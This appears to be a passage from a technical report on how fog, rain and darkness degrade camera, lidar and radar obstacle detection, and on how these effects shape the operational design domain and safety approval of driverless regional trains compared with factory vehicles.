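Because of the third column, the train's ODD can't be converted simply into requirements for the component. At a visibility of 200 metres, fog leaves a person 50 metres away with 0.05^(50/200), or 47%, of the original contrast, and one 100 metres away with 22%. A single row in the train's ODD therefore corresponds to a range of contrasts within one image, so the component's requirement has to state the distance at which it applies.

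Dusk is more complicated because the camera lengthens its exposure as the light fades. An exposure of 10 milliseconds keeps the image bright, but a train at 100 km/h moves 28 centimetres in that time, which smears nearby objects in the image. At 20 km/h it moves less than 6 centimetres. A light level that is within the component's domain at low speed can therefore be outside it at high speed.

If the domain is stated in image terms, a developer can check an image against it without knowing the weather. Fog, steam and a greasy lens can all lower contrast, so a single contrast limit partly covers all three. But fresh snow on the track can produce an image with good brightness and contrast and no blur that still looks nothing like the training data. An operator also can't use a contrast figure to decide whether to run a train. A project therefore needs limits in both image and environmental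 terms, and a record of how it derived one from the other.

The data set is a good place to keep that record. In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) argue that training data can count as detailed requirements, because the examples take the place of a written rule. They recommend describing every sample with attributes derived from the ODD and using those attributes to plan a data set that covers the whole domain. If engineers tag each image of the track with the measured visibility and the contrast of a known object, they can look up which contrasts occurred at 200 metres' visibility.

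### A component with no weather in its domain

Renault, the French car maker, has people inspect the welds on its car bodies. Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry, turned this task into a public competition in 2025. A learned component receives a photograph of a weld and returns "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown". European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* defines the ODD as the set of images for which the component should return a verdict:

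- brightness between 60 and 140 "lumens"
- a variable level of blur, caused by vibration of the production line
- rotation of the weld between −10° and 10°
- a shift of the part by 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels

The list does not include rain, fog or temperature. Daylight through a factory roof might still change the brightness, but the component's domain would cover that without listing daylight. The domain of the train's camera component would also include brightness and blur, so the two domains can share some attributes even though the components' surroundings have almost nothing in common.

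For an image outside the domain, the component must return "unknown", and a human operator then inspects the weld. The competition's scoring supports this rule. Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* sets a penalty of 3,000 for passing a defective weld and 30 for rejecting a good one. Returning "unknown" has a penalty of 20 if the weld is good and 41 if it is defective. According to Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, 500 of the 22,851 images show defects, or about 2.2%. If an image is so dark that the component can only rely on this average defect rate, passing the weld ("OK") has an expected penalty of about 66, rejecting it ("KO") about 30, and returning "unknown" about 20.

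However, the tests don't match the written ODD. The foundation and the competition page both give a rotation range of ±10°, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give ±30° when they present the example to railway engineers. The evaluation protocol also uses the larger figure, rotating images by up to 30° either way to measure robustness. It shifts images by at most 20 pixels in each direction, although the ODD allows 100. Good results on these tests therefore show robustness over three times the stated range of rotation but only a fifth of the stated shift.

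The brightness limit is also doubtful. Lumens measure the light that a lamp gives out, not the brightness of an image, so the figures may be grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Confiance AI's *FAQ* instead puts the limit at the point where a human eye can no longer see the weld, and has a similar rule for blur. This rule is workable when a person is the fallback, but two people may disagree about a dark photograph, and the organisers call one of the competitors' examples ambiguous. To avoid such disputes, they tested the detection of out-of-domain images only on photographs that people can classify easily, so the scores are little evidence of how a component behaves near the limit.

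## What do fog, heavy rain and poor light do to sensors and the models that read them?

Bad weather harms a learned component by removing information from the sensor data and by making the remaining data unlike the examples the network learned from. Developers can fix the second problem by retraining the network on foggy images, but retraining cannot help it detect a person whose outline the camera did not capture. The amount of information lost depends on the type of sensor, the weather and the distance to the object.

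### Cameras in fog

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. Between a distant person and a camera, the droplets deflect some of the person's light out of the path and deflect daylight into it from the sides. The person becomes fainter, and the grey veil in front of them becomes brighter. Koschmieder's law combines both effects for uniform fog in daylight:

L(d) = L₀ e^(−σd) + L_f (1 − e^(−σd))

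L₀ is the object's brightness up close, L_f is the brightness of the fog at the horizon, and d is the distance in metres. The extinction coefficient σ measures how strongly each metre of air weakens light. If contrast is the difference in brightness between the object and the fog behind it, divided by the fog's brightness, the law simplifies to C(d) = C₀ e^(−σd).

The formula links σ to meteorological visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. The American Meteorological Society's *Meteorological range* defines this distance for a black object, so it depends only on σ and equals ln 20 / σ, or about 3 / σ. At a visibility of 200 metres, σ is about 0.015 per metre, and the remaining contrast is 47% at 50 metres, 5% at 200 metres and 0.06% at 500 metres.

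An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, each about 0.4% of the full range. In this fog, even a black object differs from a white background by less than one level when it is more than about 370 metres away. Averaging over many pixels can reveal slightly smaller differences, but a person in a grey coat starts with much less contrast and disappears at a shorter distance.

The 5% threshold is a convention. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, an entry in a marine navigation dictionary, gives 0.05 as the agreed value for practical observations and 0.02 for ideal conditions. With 0.02, the same fog has a visibility of 261 metres instead of 200. IALA also uses the term "meteorological range" for the 0.02 version, while the American Meteorological Society uses it for 0.05. An ODD should therefore state the threshold as well as the distance.

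WMO, the UN's weather agency, advises against defining night visibility in general as the distance at which people can see lights of moderate intensity. A signal lamp may be visible from a kilometre away when an unlit person 50 metres away is not.

### Water on the lens, glare and darkness

Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, survey the sensors that railways use or could use where roads cross the track. They distinguish fog and haze, which are fairly steady, from rain, snow and hail, which change from one image to the next. A falling raindrop dims and smears a small part of the image, especially along the edges of objects. The drop has moved by the next frame, so software can remove many of the streaks by comparing frames.

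A drop on the lens is worse than a falling one because it stays in place and changes the focus behind it. Snow and ice can cover the lens completely. *DinoRADE* (2026) estimates how often weather blocked the camera in K-Radar, a driving data set of 35,000 frames with camera, lidar and radar recordings. The camera was partly blocked in about 7,500 frames, heavily blocked in 4,800 and fully blocked in 4,900, or about half of the data set in total. These shares do not apply to ordinary driving, because K-Radar deliberately includes a lot of bad weather. Still, in snow, a wiper or a heated cover may help a camera more than a better network would.

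Fog also scatters light from lamps. Yan and Bengtsson describe halos around street lamps and headlights, and a veil of glare when droplets send the light back towards the camera. Turning up a train's headlights in thick fog may therefore brighten the fog more than the track.

Darkness adds noise to a camera's images, and longer exposures add motion blur. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri simulated the effect on a car in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* and found that the camera's forward detection range fell from 204.8 metres by day to 135.0 metres at night. They derive a minimum range of 150 metres at 130 km/h from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, so the camera alone is not enough at night at that speed. Adding a lidar raised the night range to 193.4 metres.

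Eichenseer and colleagues respond by excluding night driving from the camera-only car's ODD. A lower speed limit at night might have been enough, since the regulation bases the required range on speed. Their method would also need changes to work for fog, because they used the simulator CARLA. According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), CARLA's simulated bad weather mainly affects the camera and leaves lidar and radar idealised.

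### Lidar loses light in both directions

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. It supplies its own light and so works in the dark, but fog weakens every pulse on the way out and on the way back. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* explains that visibility sensors measure meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. If that range is 200 metres, a pulse that reflects off a person 100 metres away travels 200 metres in total and returns with 5% of its clear-air strength. For a person 200 metres away, the figure is 0.25%. These figures assume that fog weakens the laser about as much as visible light, which is roughly true because the droplets are larger than either wavelength.

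Even in clear air, the return from a large target weakens with the square of the distance. With this loss added to the loss from fog, a lidar that can just detect such a target at 200 metres in clear air will detect it only up to about 70 metres in this fog. A camera still has 35% of the original contrast at that distance, so in daylight fog a lidar may well fail before a camera.

Droplets also reflect some of the pulse back, which creates false points in front of the sensor. Software can delete isolated points, which works for scattered snowflakes, but Yan and Bengtsson note that the false points in rain and fog often form dense curtains in which every point has many neighbours. Deleting weak returns works better, but it could also delete a person in a dark coat, which reflects little laser light. Full-waveform lidar avoids some of these errors by recording the entire returning signal, in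 which the early echo from the fog is separate from the later echo from a solid object. So far its users are mainly aerial surveyors and researchers with prototypes.

### Radar works in fog but has poor resolution

Vehicle radar typically uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so they barely scatter the waves. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* draws on studies that found fog and rain have negligible effects on radar but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras.

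Rain affects radar more than fog does, because large raindrops are comparable in size to the waves. Yan and Bengtsson give the received power as

P_r = P_t G² λ² σ_t M⁴ e^(−2γr) / ((4π)³ r⁴)

where P_t is the transmitted power, G the antenna gain, λ the wavelength, σ_t the target's radar cross-section (how strongly it reflects), M a factor for reflections from the surroundings, and r the distance. The rain enters through γ, which grows with the rainfall rate. The factor of 2 is there because the signal passes through the rain twice, as it does with lidar.

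If heavy rain weakens a radar beam by 10 decibels per kilometre in each direction, a plausible loss at 25 mm/h, a radar that can just detect a target at 200 metres in dry air will detect it only within about 165 metres. Rain also reflects some of the signal back and adds interference, so the real range may be shorter. The loss is still small compared with that of lidar in fog.

The disadvantage of long waves is coarse angular resolution. A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With 4-millimetre waves and a 10-centimetre antenna, the beam is about 0.04 radians wide, or 8 metres at a distance of 200 metres. Such a radar could not easily distinguish a person standing between the rails from one standing beside them.

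Yan and Bengtsson argue that merging two nearby objects does little harm in practice, because detecting that something is there matters more for safety than telling the objects apart. This is convincing for a level crossing, where anything large in the monitored area is a reason to stop the train, but less so for a sensor on the train itself, because the train passes people on platforms many times a day and cannot brake for each of them.

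Small targets are a further problem. In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) trained a radar-only detector on K-Radar. When it had to detect several kinds of road user, its average precision was 56.8 for cars but only 5.4 for pedestrians. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the low pedestrian score to weak reflections from people, interference from larger objects and the small number of pedestrians in the data. More data would probably help, but this detector cannot make up for a camera that fails to detect people in fog.

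### Thermal cameras and combinations of sensors

Yan and Bengtsson rate how well each sensor withstands bad conditions. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements.

| Sensor | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Low | Glare, rain and fog; a single camera gives little depth information |
| Stereo camera | Medium | Still depends on visibility |
| Thermal or night-vision camera | Medium to high | Poor at distinguishing objects |
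| Lidar | Medium | Rain and dense fog; cost |
| Radar | Very high | Coarse resolution |
| Inductive loop in the track | High | Detects only metal |

The higher rating for stereo cameras is doubtful, since fog reduces contrast equally in the images from both lenses. An inductive loop works in any fog but doesn't detect pedestrians, so a high weather rating is little evidence that a sensor suits the task.

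A thermal camera records heat instead of reflected light, so it can detect people and animals in complete darkness, but it is much less useful for detecting a rock or fallen tree at the same temperature as its surroundings. Its advantage in fog is uncertain. Yan and Bengtsson's table describes thermal and night-vision cameras as robust in fog, but their introduction lists thermal cameras among the sensors that weather easily affects. Both can be true, because thin fog lets far more heat radiation through than thick fog.

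No single sensor copes with everything, so engineers combine several, which they call sensor fusion. They can do this at three stages:

- *Data-level fusion* combines the raw measurements. It keeps the most detail, but a fault in one sensor can spoil the result for all of them.
- *Feature-level fusion* combines the patterns that a network has extracted from each sensor.
- *Decision-level fusion* combines finished detections, for example by a vote. It tolerates the failure of a sensor but discards weak evidence. A faint shape in the camera image and a faint lidar echo may each fall below the threshold, although together they would point to a person.

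### An experiment with rain and smog machines

Guo and Rambach (2025), in *SynRailObs*, tested camera-based obstacle detectors on a railway site with artificial weather. Because real pictures of obstacles on tracks are rare, they made composite images for training:

1. They took 10,000 background images from videos of trains in China, Vietnam, Italy, Switzerland and Spain, in sunny, rainy and snowy weather.
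2. They cut people, animals, vehicles and rocks out of public data sets and AI-generated pictures. They also made random shapes with random textures to represent obstacles that nobody had thought of.
3. They pasted these objects onto the track area and scaled them to fit the perspective.
4. They adjusted the colours and lighting so that the objects matched the background.

Guo and Rambach tested detectors on real images from an 80-metre site in Chengdu. They placed obstacles on the site, fixed a camera 4 metres above the ground, and used rain and smog simulators to change the conditions. They scored each detector by mean average precision (mAP) at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

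| Condition | YOLOv5-s | RE-DETR | Faster-RCNN | nanodet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.7 | 63.7 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Rain | 52.4 | 53.9 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Fog | 38.9 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 36.1 |
| Dark | 31.8 | 34.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |

The paper gives RE-DETR's score in fog as 0.468, which presumably means 46.8. YOLOv5-s, a small, fast detector, lost about a tenth of its normal score in rain, a third in fog and nearly half in the dark. Guo and Rambach call the results in fog and darkness unacceptable for safety-critical use.

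Distance mattered as much as weather. YOLOv5-m, a larger version of the same detector, scored 72.4 for obstacles within 15 metres and 43.7 at 60 to 75 metres. At 70 metres, an obstacle covered fewer than 20 pixels. The published scores cover weather and distance separately, so they do not measure how well a detector finds a distant person in fog, the hardest and most important case for a train.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of missing information from that of unfamiliar images. The training backgrounds included rain but hardly any fog or darkness, and Guo and Rambach suggest this as a likely reason for the poor scores. A network trained on foggy tracks might have done much better on the same test images. The paper also does not give the smog's density as a visibility in metres, so nobody can compare the result with an ODD limit of, say, 200 metres.

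The site also limited the tests. The train was not moving, so there was no vibration, motion blur or rain driven against the lens by the train's speed. The range extended only to 80 metres, but a regional train at speed needs several hundred metres to stop. Guo and Rambach also report accuracies above 90% for whole events, but each result was a majority vote over the frames of a 15-second video. A train at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. It is also unclear whether machine-made fog is valid evidence about natural fog.

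### Current detectors in real bad weather

*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) tested three detectors on real road images. YOLOv8 is fast enough for a car, Co-DETR is a larger detector, and SAM3 is a very large general-purpose vision model that is too slow for real-time driving. The test set had 25 combinations of route, weather and light, with 30 images of each. The scores are mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This measure is stricter than the one used for SynRailObs, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

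| Scenario | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, direct sunlight | 34.9 | 54.6 | 50.1 |
| Highway, fog | 16.8 | 42.8 | 55.7 |
| Highway, rain | 19.5 | 47.2 | 43.5 |
| Highway, no light | 12.9 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Rural, direct sunlight | 48.8 | 76.4 | 72.4 |
| Rural, fog | 53.1 | 78.1 | 73.1 |

In highway fog, SAM3 scored more than three times as high as YOLOv8 on identical images. The images therefore contained much more information than YOLOv8 used, so its low score was largely due to the network. In the dark, all three detectors did badly on the highway. Gohari and colleagues attribute this to motion blur and missing contrast, which a better network can do little about.

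They then used SAM3 to label many other images automatically and trained YOLOv8 on those labels. Its score in highway fog rose from 16.8 to 45.5, and its average over all conditions rose from 34.2 to 50.2. The fog gain is impressive because the network runs no slower. But the training and test images came from the same recording campaign, sampled every half second, so some training images probably show nearly the same scene as a test image. The gain may be smaller on an unfamiliar road.

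All three detectors scored slightly higher in rural fog than in rural sunlight. The foggy scenes were probably easier for some reason other than the fog, perhaps because the vehicles in them were closer. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since each scenario had only 30 images.

The same problem affects K-Radar. Leitgeb and colleagues' radar detector, trained only on cars, scored 60.7 in normal weather and 85.4 in fog. They attribute such differences to the number of labelled objects and their distances in each kind of weather. Voxel-RCNN, a lidar detector in the same comparison, scored 81.8 in normal weather but 48.8 in fog. If the foggy scenes were easier, the fog itself lowered the lidar detector's score by more than 33 points.

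Combining sensors helps, but a blocked camera can make the combination worse. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) adds a camera to a detector that used lidar and radar, then retrains the whole system. The table gives average precision for cars, with bounding boxes compared as viewed from above.

| State of the camera image | Lidar and radar | Camera added | Camera added, with reliability map |
|---|---|---|---|
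| Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Partly blocked | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| Fully blocked | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

The reliability map estimates how far the system can trust the camera in each part of the image, and the system reduces the camera's influence wherever the estimate is low. Park and colleagues trained the map by comparing camera features with lidar and radar features at the same points, in images they had labelled as clear or fully blocked. When the camera was fully blocked, the map only brought the score back to that of lidar and radar alone, which is as much as anyone could expect. The remaining weakness is heavy snow, where the complete system scored 60.4, compared with 82.0 in normal weather.

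These results apply to cars up to 72 metres ahead and 6.4 metres to either side. The system processed about four frames per second on the graphics card that Park and colleagues used, so a train at 100 km/h would travel almost 7 metres between frames. Neither the range nor the frame rate is enough for a regional train.

Real fog data remain scarce even for roads. *FogDrive* (2026) lists only about 1,000 fog images in ACDC, a collection of bad-weather driving scenes, and 101 images in the Foggy Driving set.

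*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) presents the first benchmark suite for railway perception, with 2,500 real images for detecting objects and rails. Training on railway images raised the best detector's average precision for people from 54.5 to 71.2, at an overlap of 0.5. For bicycles it reached only 15.3. The images cover various weather conditions, but the paper reports scores by object class and difficulty rather than by weather, so a railway cannot use them to find out how far the 71.2 would fall in fog.

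## Why does fog matter so much for a driverless regional train and so little for a factory vehicle?

Fog shortens the distance at which a camera or lidar can detect a person, and how much this matters depends on how far ahead the vehicle needs to detect people. Schnitzer and colleagues contrast the train with the factory vehicle without explaining the difference, and Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) do the same, almost word for word, in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. Schnitzer and colleagues come closest to an explanation when they recommend setting the performance threshold for each condition according to its likelihood and severity. Those two factors explain part of the contrast, but stopping distance, the consequences of stopping and control over the surroundings matter at least as much.

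### The distance needed to stop

When a system detects an obstacle, the vehicle continues at full speed v for a short delay t and then brakes with a deceleration a. Before it stops, it travels

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A regional train at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) that brakes at 0.8 m/s² after a one-second delay covers 33 metres during the delay and 694 while braking, or about 730 metres in total. A factory vehicle at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² after half a second needs about 1.9 metres to stop. The train is 22 times as fast but needs almost 400 times the distance, mainly because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

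These values are illustrative, but published ones are similar. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, calculates a stopping distance of 652 metres from 130 km/h, assuming a deceleration of 1 m/s² and no delay. A freight train pulling 2,000 tonnes at 80 km/h needs about 700 metres to stop under the national rules of most EU countries, according to CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*. That corresponds to a deceleration of about 0.35 m/s², roughly a third of the rate Tagiew assumes.

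The delay is the least certain value. Wasle et al. (2023) point out that reasonable estimates of train drivers' reaction times are lacking, and an automated system also needs time to confirm a detection and build up brake pressure. An extra second adds 33 metres, or less than 5%, to the train's stopping distance of 730 metres. For the factory vehicle, it adds 1.5 metres and nearly doubles the stopping distance, so its developers should worry more about processing time than about fog.

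The next table converts stopping distances into the visibility needed to stop in time. It uses the earlier example detector, which needs 20% of a person's original contrast and so can detect the person at distances up to about 54% of the visibility.

| Vehicle and speed | Stopping distance (m) | Visibility the detector needs (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Train, 120 km/h | 728 | 1,360 |
| Train, 100 km/h | 510 | 950 |
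| Train, 80 km/h | 331 | 620 |
| Train, 60 km/h | 190 | 350 |
| Train, 40 km/h | 88 | 160 |
| Factory vehicle, 5.4 km/h | 1.9 | 3.5 |

Meteorologists usually define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres. At 120 km/h, this train would have to slow down even in mist. The factory vehicle could cope with fog thicker than almost any that occurs outdoors.

If the train could detect people as far away as visibility allows, it could travel at about 62 km/h when visibility is 200 metres. The example detector reaches only 107 metres in such fog, which limits the train to about 44 km/h. The train's illustrative ODD is also wrong to allow 120 km/h whenever visibility is at least 1,000 metres. At 1,000 metres of visibility, the detector reaches 537 metres, which is enough to stop from only about 103 km/h. The engineers would have to raise the threshold to 1,360 metres or add an intermediate speed limit.

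Heavy rain can shorten the sensors' view ahead, and it also makes the rails slippery. If the deceleration falls from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s², the stopping distance from 120 km/h grows to about 960 metres. Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023), from an EU rail research partnership, includes a function that estimates the grip between wheel and rail from the detected rain or snow, so that the train can adjust its braking. A wet factory floor also reduces a vehicle's braking, but the vehicle's stopping distance is much shorter than a train's.

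### Harm, likelihood and the cost of stopping

Late detection is a serious problem for a train because braking over a short distance removes little of its speed. A train running at 120 km/h that detects a person 200 metres ahead still hits them at about 105 km/h. Tagiew cites a German standard that counts a collision with a person as fatal at any train speed, although more than a third of the people killed or seriously injured by moving trains in the EU in 2021 survived. The standard counts a collision with a car as fatal to the car's driver if the train is going faster than 40 km/h. To slow from 120 to 40 km/h before impact, the train would have to detect the car about 650 metres ahead.

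Late detection is still useful. Tagiew argues that developers should ask how far away a system detects obstacles, rather than whether it detects them, because earlier braking lowers the impact speed and the horn gives people time to escape. If the example train detects someone 107 metres ahead in fog and sounds its horn after the one-second delay, the person has about 2.3 seconds to get away. That might be enough for someone walking across the track, but probably not for someone in a stalled car.

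The factory vehicle moves at roughly walking pace, and most people can step out of its way. A heavily loaded one can still crush a person against a wall, so its developers can't treat a failure to detect someone as harmless. But a sensor with a range of only a few metres is often enough to prevent the collision.

How often fog occurs also matters, because even a fairly rare condition can use up the whole allowance for failures. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning that the system may fail in at most one of every hundred situations in which it has to act. Suppose again, with an invented figure, that fog is present for 2% of a train's running time, and that obstacles are as common in fog as in clear weather. A detector that finds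 every obstacle in clear weather and none in fog then fails 2% of the time, twice the target. To meet the target, it would also have to find at least half of the obstacles in fog. The true share of running time in fog depends on the line, so a railway would need weather records for its own route. Inside a factory hall, natural fog is almost never present.

The consequences of a stop then limit how cautious each vehicle can be. A factory vehicle can halt whenever it detects something unclear and move on when the path is free. A false stop delays it by a few seconds, unless it blocks a busy aisle. Tagiew notes that many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped completely, and that such stops delay other trains and can damage the vehicle. He cites an earlier German project, KOMPAS, which proposed at most one false emergency stop in 10,000 hours. For a detector that processes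 ten images a second, that is one false stop in 360 million images.

Fog makes this limit harder to meet. A developer can lower the detection threshold to catch the faint outline of a person, but the detector will then also react to more bushes and signs. Tagiew ranks avoiding false stops above detecting obstacles early, because a clear track is much more common than a blocked one. That reasonably explains why false stops are the harder technical problem, but it is a poor basis for judging which error does more harm.

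A railway could instead run slowly in fog. On a 20-kilometre stretch without stops, a train at 120 km/h takes 10 minutes, while one limited to 44 km/h takes 27. The delay spreads to other trains on the same track. Europe's Rail describes a central system that sends a temporary speed limit to every train near dense fog, heavy rain or strong wind, and then recalculates the timetable. Europe's Rail does not specify the limit.

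### Who controls the surroundings

A factory owner can decide who enters the hall, mark lanes on the floor, install lamps, and move a process that produces steam. A railway can't control an open line in this way. Tagiew considers fencing off main lines economically unjustifiable, so people and animals can reach the track in any weather.

By contrast, physical barriers keep obstacles off the tracks of driverless metros, which now run on more than 80 lines in 48 cities, according to *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025). On any above-ground section of such a line, a train in fog does not need to detect obstacles 700 metres ahead, because the barriers and signalling take the place of an obstacle detector.

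The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless freight trains in Australia without such barriers. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, explain that these trains do not need obstacle detection because they cross only desert. Their stopping distances are presumably longer than a regional train's, so a long stopping distance creates a requirement to see through fog only if there is also a realistic chance that something is on the track.

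Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* notes that highly automated systems are already possible where the ODD is tightly restricted, as with driverless underground trains and robots in safety cages. In open surroundings, engineers usually have to accept less automation or very low speeds. The factory vehicle moves slowly in a restricted indoor environment, while the regional train travels faster and in open surroundings.

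### Human drivers often cannot stop in time either

Human drivers cannot always stop a train within the distance they can see, though the stopping-distance argument seems to require this. On most lines, they follow signals, which show that the section ahead is free of other trains. They run too fast to stop in time for a person who comes into view, and they continue to do so in fog.

Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, collected published measurements of how far ahead drivers detect objects. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), a government institute. These are some of the results:

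| Object | Distance at detection |
|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m (median) |
| Passenger car, by day | 300 m (median) |
| Person, by day | 240 m (median) |
| Person or passenger car, at night | Under 60 m (median) |
| Adult-sized target, very clear air | 323 m (mean), from 147 to 600 m |
| Child-sized target, very clear air | 186 m (mean), from 106 to 320 m |
| Fallen rock, from accident records | 30 m (median) |

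With the braking values used above, a driver who sees a person at 240 metres can stop from about 68 km/h, and one who sees a person at 60 metres can stop from about 32 km/h. Regional trains run much faster than that every night, and darkness is far more common than fog. In daytime fog with 200 metres of visibility, the example detector finds a person at 107 metres, which is better than a typical driver does at night. Requiring a driverless train to stop within sight would therefore hold it to a much stricter standard than the one applied to today's railway.

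Lahneche and colleagues tried to estimate how many collisions drivers prevent. Railways record collisions but rarely record the obstacles for which a driver stopped in time, so the researchers had to infer how often obstacles occur. They assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves. If so, every obstacle in those conditions leads to a recorded accident, and the accident rate there equals the obstacle rate.

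Straight track in daylight made up 41.6% of running on a European regional network but only 33.7% of the 611 accidents studied. Compared with the accident rate at night or in curves, this implies that drivers prevent about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a 95% range from 16% to 40%. The method assumes that drivers prevent no collisions at night or in curves, so the figure for all conditions is 28% of 41.6%, or about 12%.

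The 12% is only a rough estimate. The study's threshold for a curve is a radius of 10 kilometres, which is nearly straight. Drivers surely stop in time in some of these curves, and slow trains can stop for obstacles at night, which would make the estimate too low. On the other hand, collisions with wild animals are among the three most common types in the data. If animals cross the track more often in the dark, some of the success attributed to drivers is due to fewer animals on the track by day. The study also does not separate out fog, which Lahneche and colleagues describe as uncommon in the region.

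Still, both kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and the objection refutes the simple rule that a driverless train must always be able to stop within the distance it can see. Europe's Rail applies that rule only when a train is already driving on sight, for example while coupling to another train in fog. The train then measures the visibility and lowers its speed so that it can always stop within that distance.

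Fog still matters despite this objection. A driver who sees a person too late still sounds the horn and brakes, but a learned component that has never encountered fog might do neither. German operating rules also make permission to drive depend on what the driver can see and already knows. Under DB InfraGO's *Fahrdienstvorschrift*, a driver who doesn't know the route and has no colleague aboard who does must adapt to the line and the visibility, and may not exceed 100 km/h on main lines. A driverless train can replace route knowledge with a digital map, but the map can't show a person who has just stepped onto the track.

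### Two routes to approval

How well the train must perform in fog depends on how its manufacturer argues that it is safe. EU rules allow three approaches: following accepted codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Tagiew considers only the last two available, because no code of practice yet exists for AI obstacle detection.

Tagiew and Balaji propose the human driver as the reference system for the comparison. The rules require a reference system to have similar functions and interfaces and to work under similar operational and environmental conditions. Driverless metros don't qualify because, as Thomas and Conrad note, they run in a protected environment. A human driver on the same line qualifies more easily, but the manufacturer then needs to know how well drivers detect obstacles in fog.

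None of the measurements that Tagiew and Balaji collected were made in fog. Their own data set, from a DZSF project, contains 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, that appeared about 800 metres ahead. The experimenters varied the cube's size and contrast, the train's speed and the train protection system, but not the weather.

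*Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* (Milius, Cogan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results and found that size, contrast and speed all had significant effects on reaction time, with size having at least twice the effect of contrast. The contrast result is a poor substitute for a test in fog, because fog reduces contrast more with every metre of distance. In fog with 200 metres of visibility, a cube 800 metres away keeps less than 0.001 per cent of its original contrast. The cube would come into view gradually, so a reaction time would have no clear starting point. The distance at detection would be a better measure.

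The simulator results probably also overstate how well human drivers detect obstacles. The participants knew that cubes would appear, and Milius and colleagues cite earlier research in which people detected unexpected objects at only half the distance of expected ones. The published data also do not count cubes that drivers missed. In fog, people can overestimate the distance to an object by up to 60%, according to another study in the same review, so an obstacle 100 metres away may seem to be 160 metres away. A lidar avoids this error because it measures distance directly, but it may receive no echo.

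Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that colour cameras resemble human eyes closely enough to count as a similar interface. A system with different sensors does not qualify for the simple comparison with humans and has to show at least equal safety in another way. Radar works far better in fog than a camera, so adding it could make the train safer but make this route to approval harder. Regulators should avoid giving manufacturers this reason to leave radar out.

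Comparing averages would also hide poor performance in fog. If drivers prevent about 12% of collisions overall, a detector with a good thermal camera might beat that figure through its performance at night and still be useless in fog. The manufacturer therefore needs to compare the driver and the system separately in fog, darkness and clear daylight. DIN SPEC 91516 (DIN, 2025) sets out metrics and measurement methods for drivers' performance, including detection distance and the rate of avoided accidents. It could be the basis for this comparison once someone has measured drivers in fog.

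Explicit risk estimation needs different data. Tagiew gives the limits as a probability of less than 10⁻⁷ per hour for an accident with one death and less than 10⁻⁹ per hour for an accident with several deaths. To show that a train meets these limits, an analyst has to combine the detector's performance with the timetable, the brakes, the route's geometry, the frequency of obstacles and the consequences of a collision. The analyst also needs to know how often fog occurs on that line and how dense it is.

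The limits make sense only for accidents caused by a system failure. Lahneche and colleagues estimate that each train in their region runs roughly 2,700 hours a year and hits a person about once every one to two years, a rate 2,000 to 4,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Many of these cases are probably suicides, which EU statistics do not count as accidents, but a better detector could not close so large a gap. The analyst must therefore decide what counts as a failure in fog. If a person steps onto the track 100 metres ahead of a train at 120 km/h, no detector can prevent the collision, but one could argue that the train should have been going more slowly.

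An hourly limit also doesn't specify whether the risk may be averaged over the year. Suppose it may, fog again makes up 2% of running time, and clear weather accounts for half of the permitted risk. The accident rate in fog can then reach 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 50 times the rate in clear weather. Society accepts some variation of this kind on roads, which are also more dangerous in fog. But passengers on a foggy morning would face the higher risk without knowing it, so a safety case should report the figure for fog separately even if the average meets the limit.

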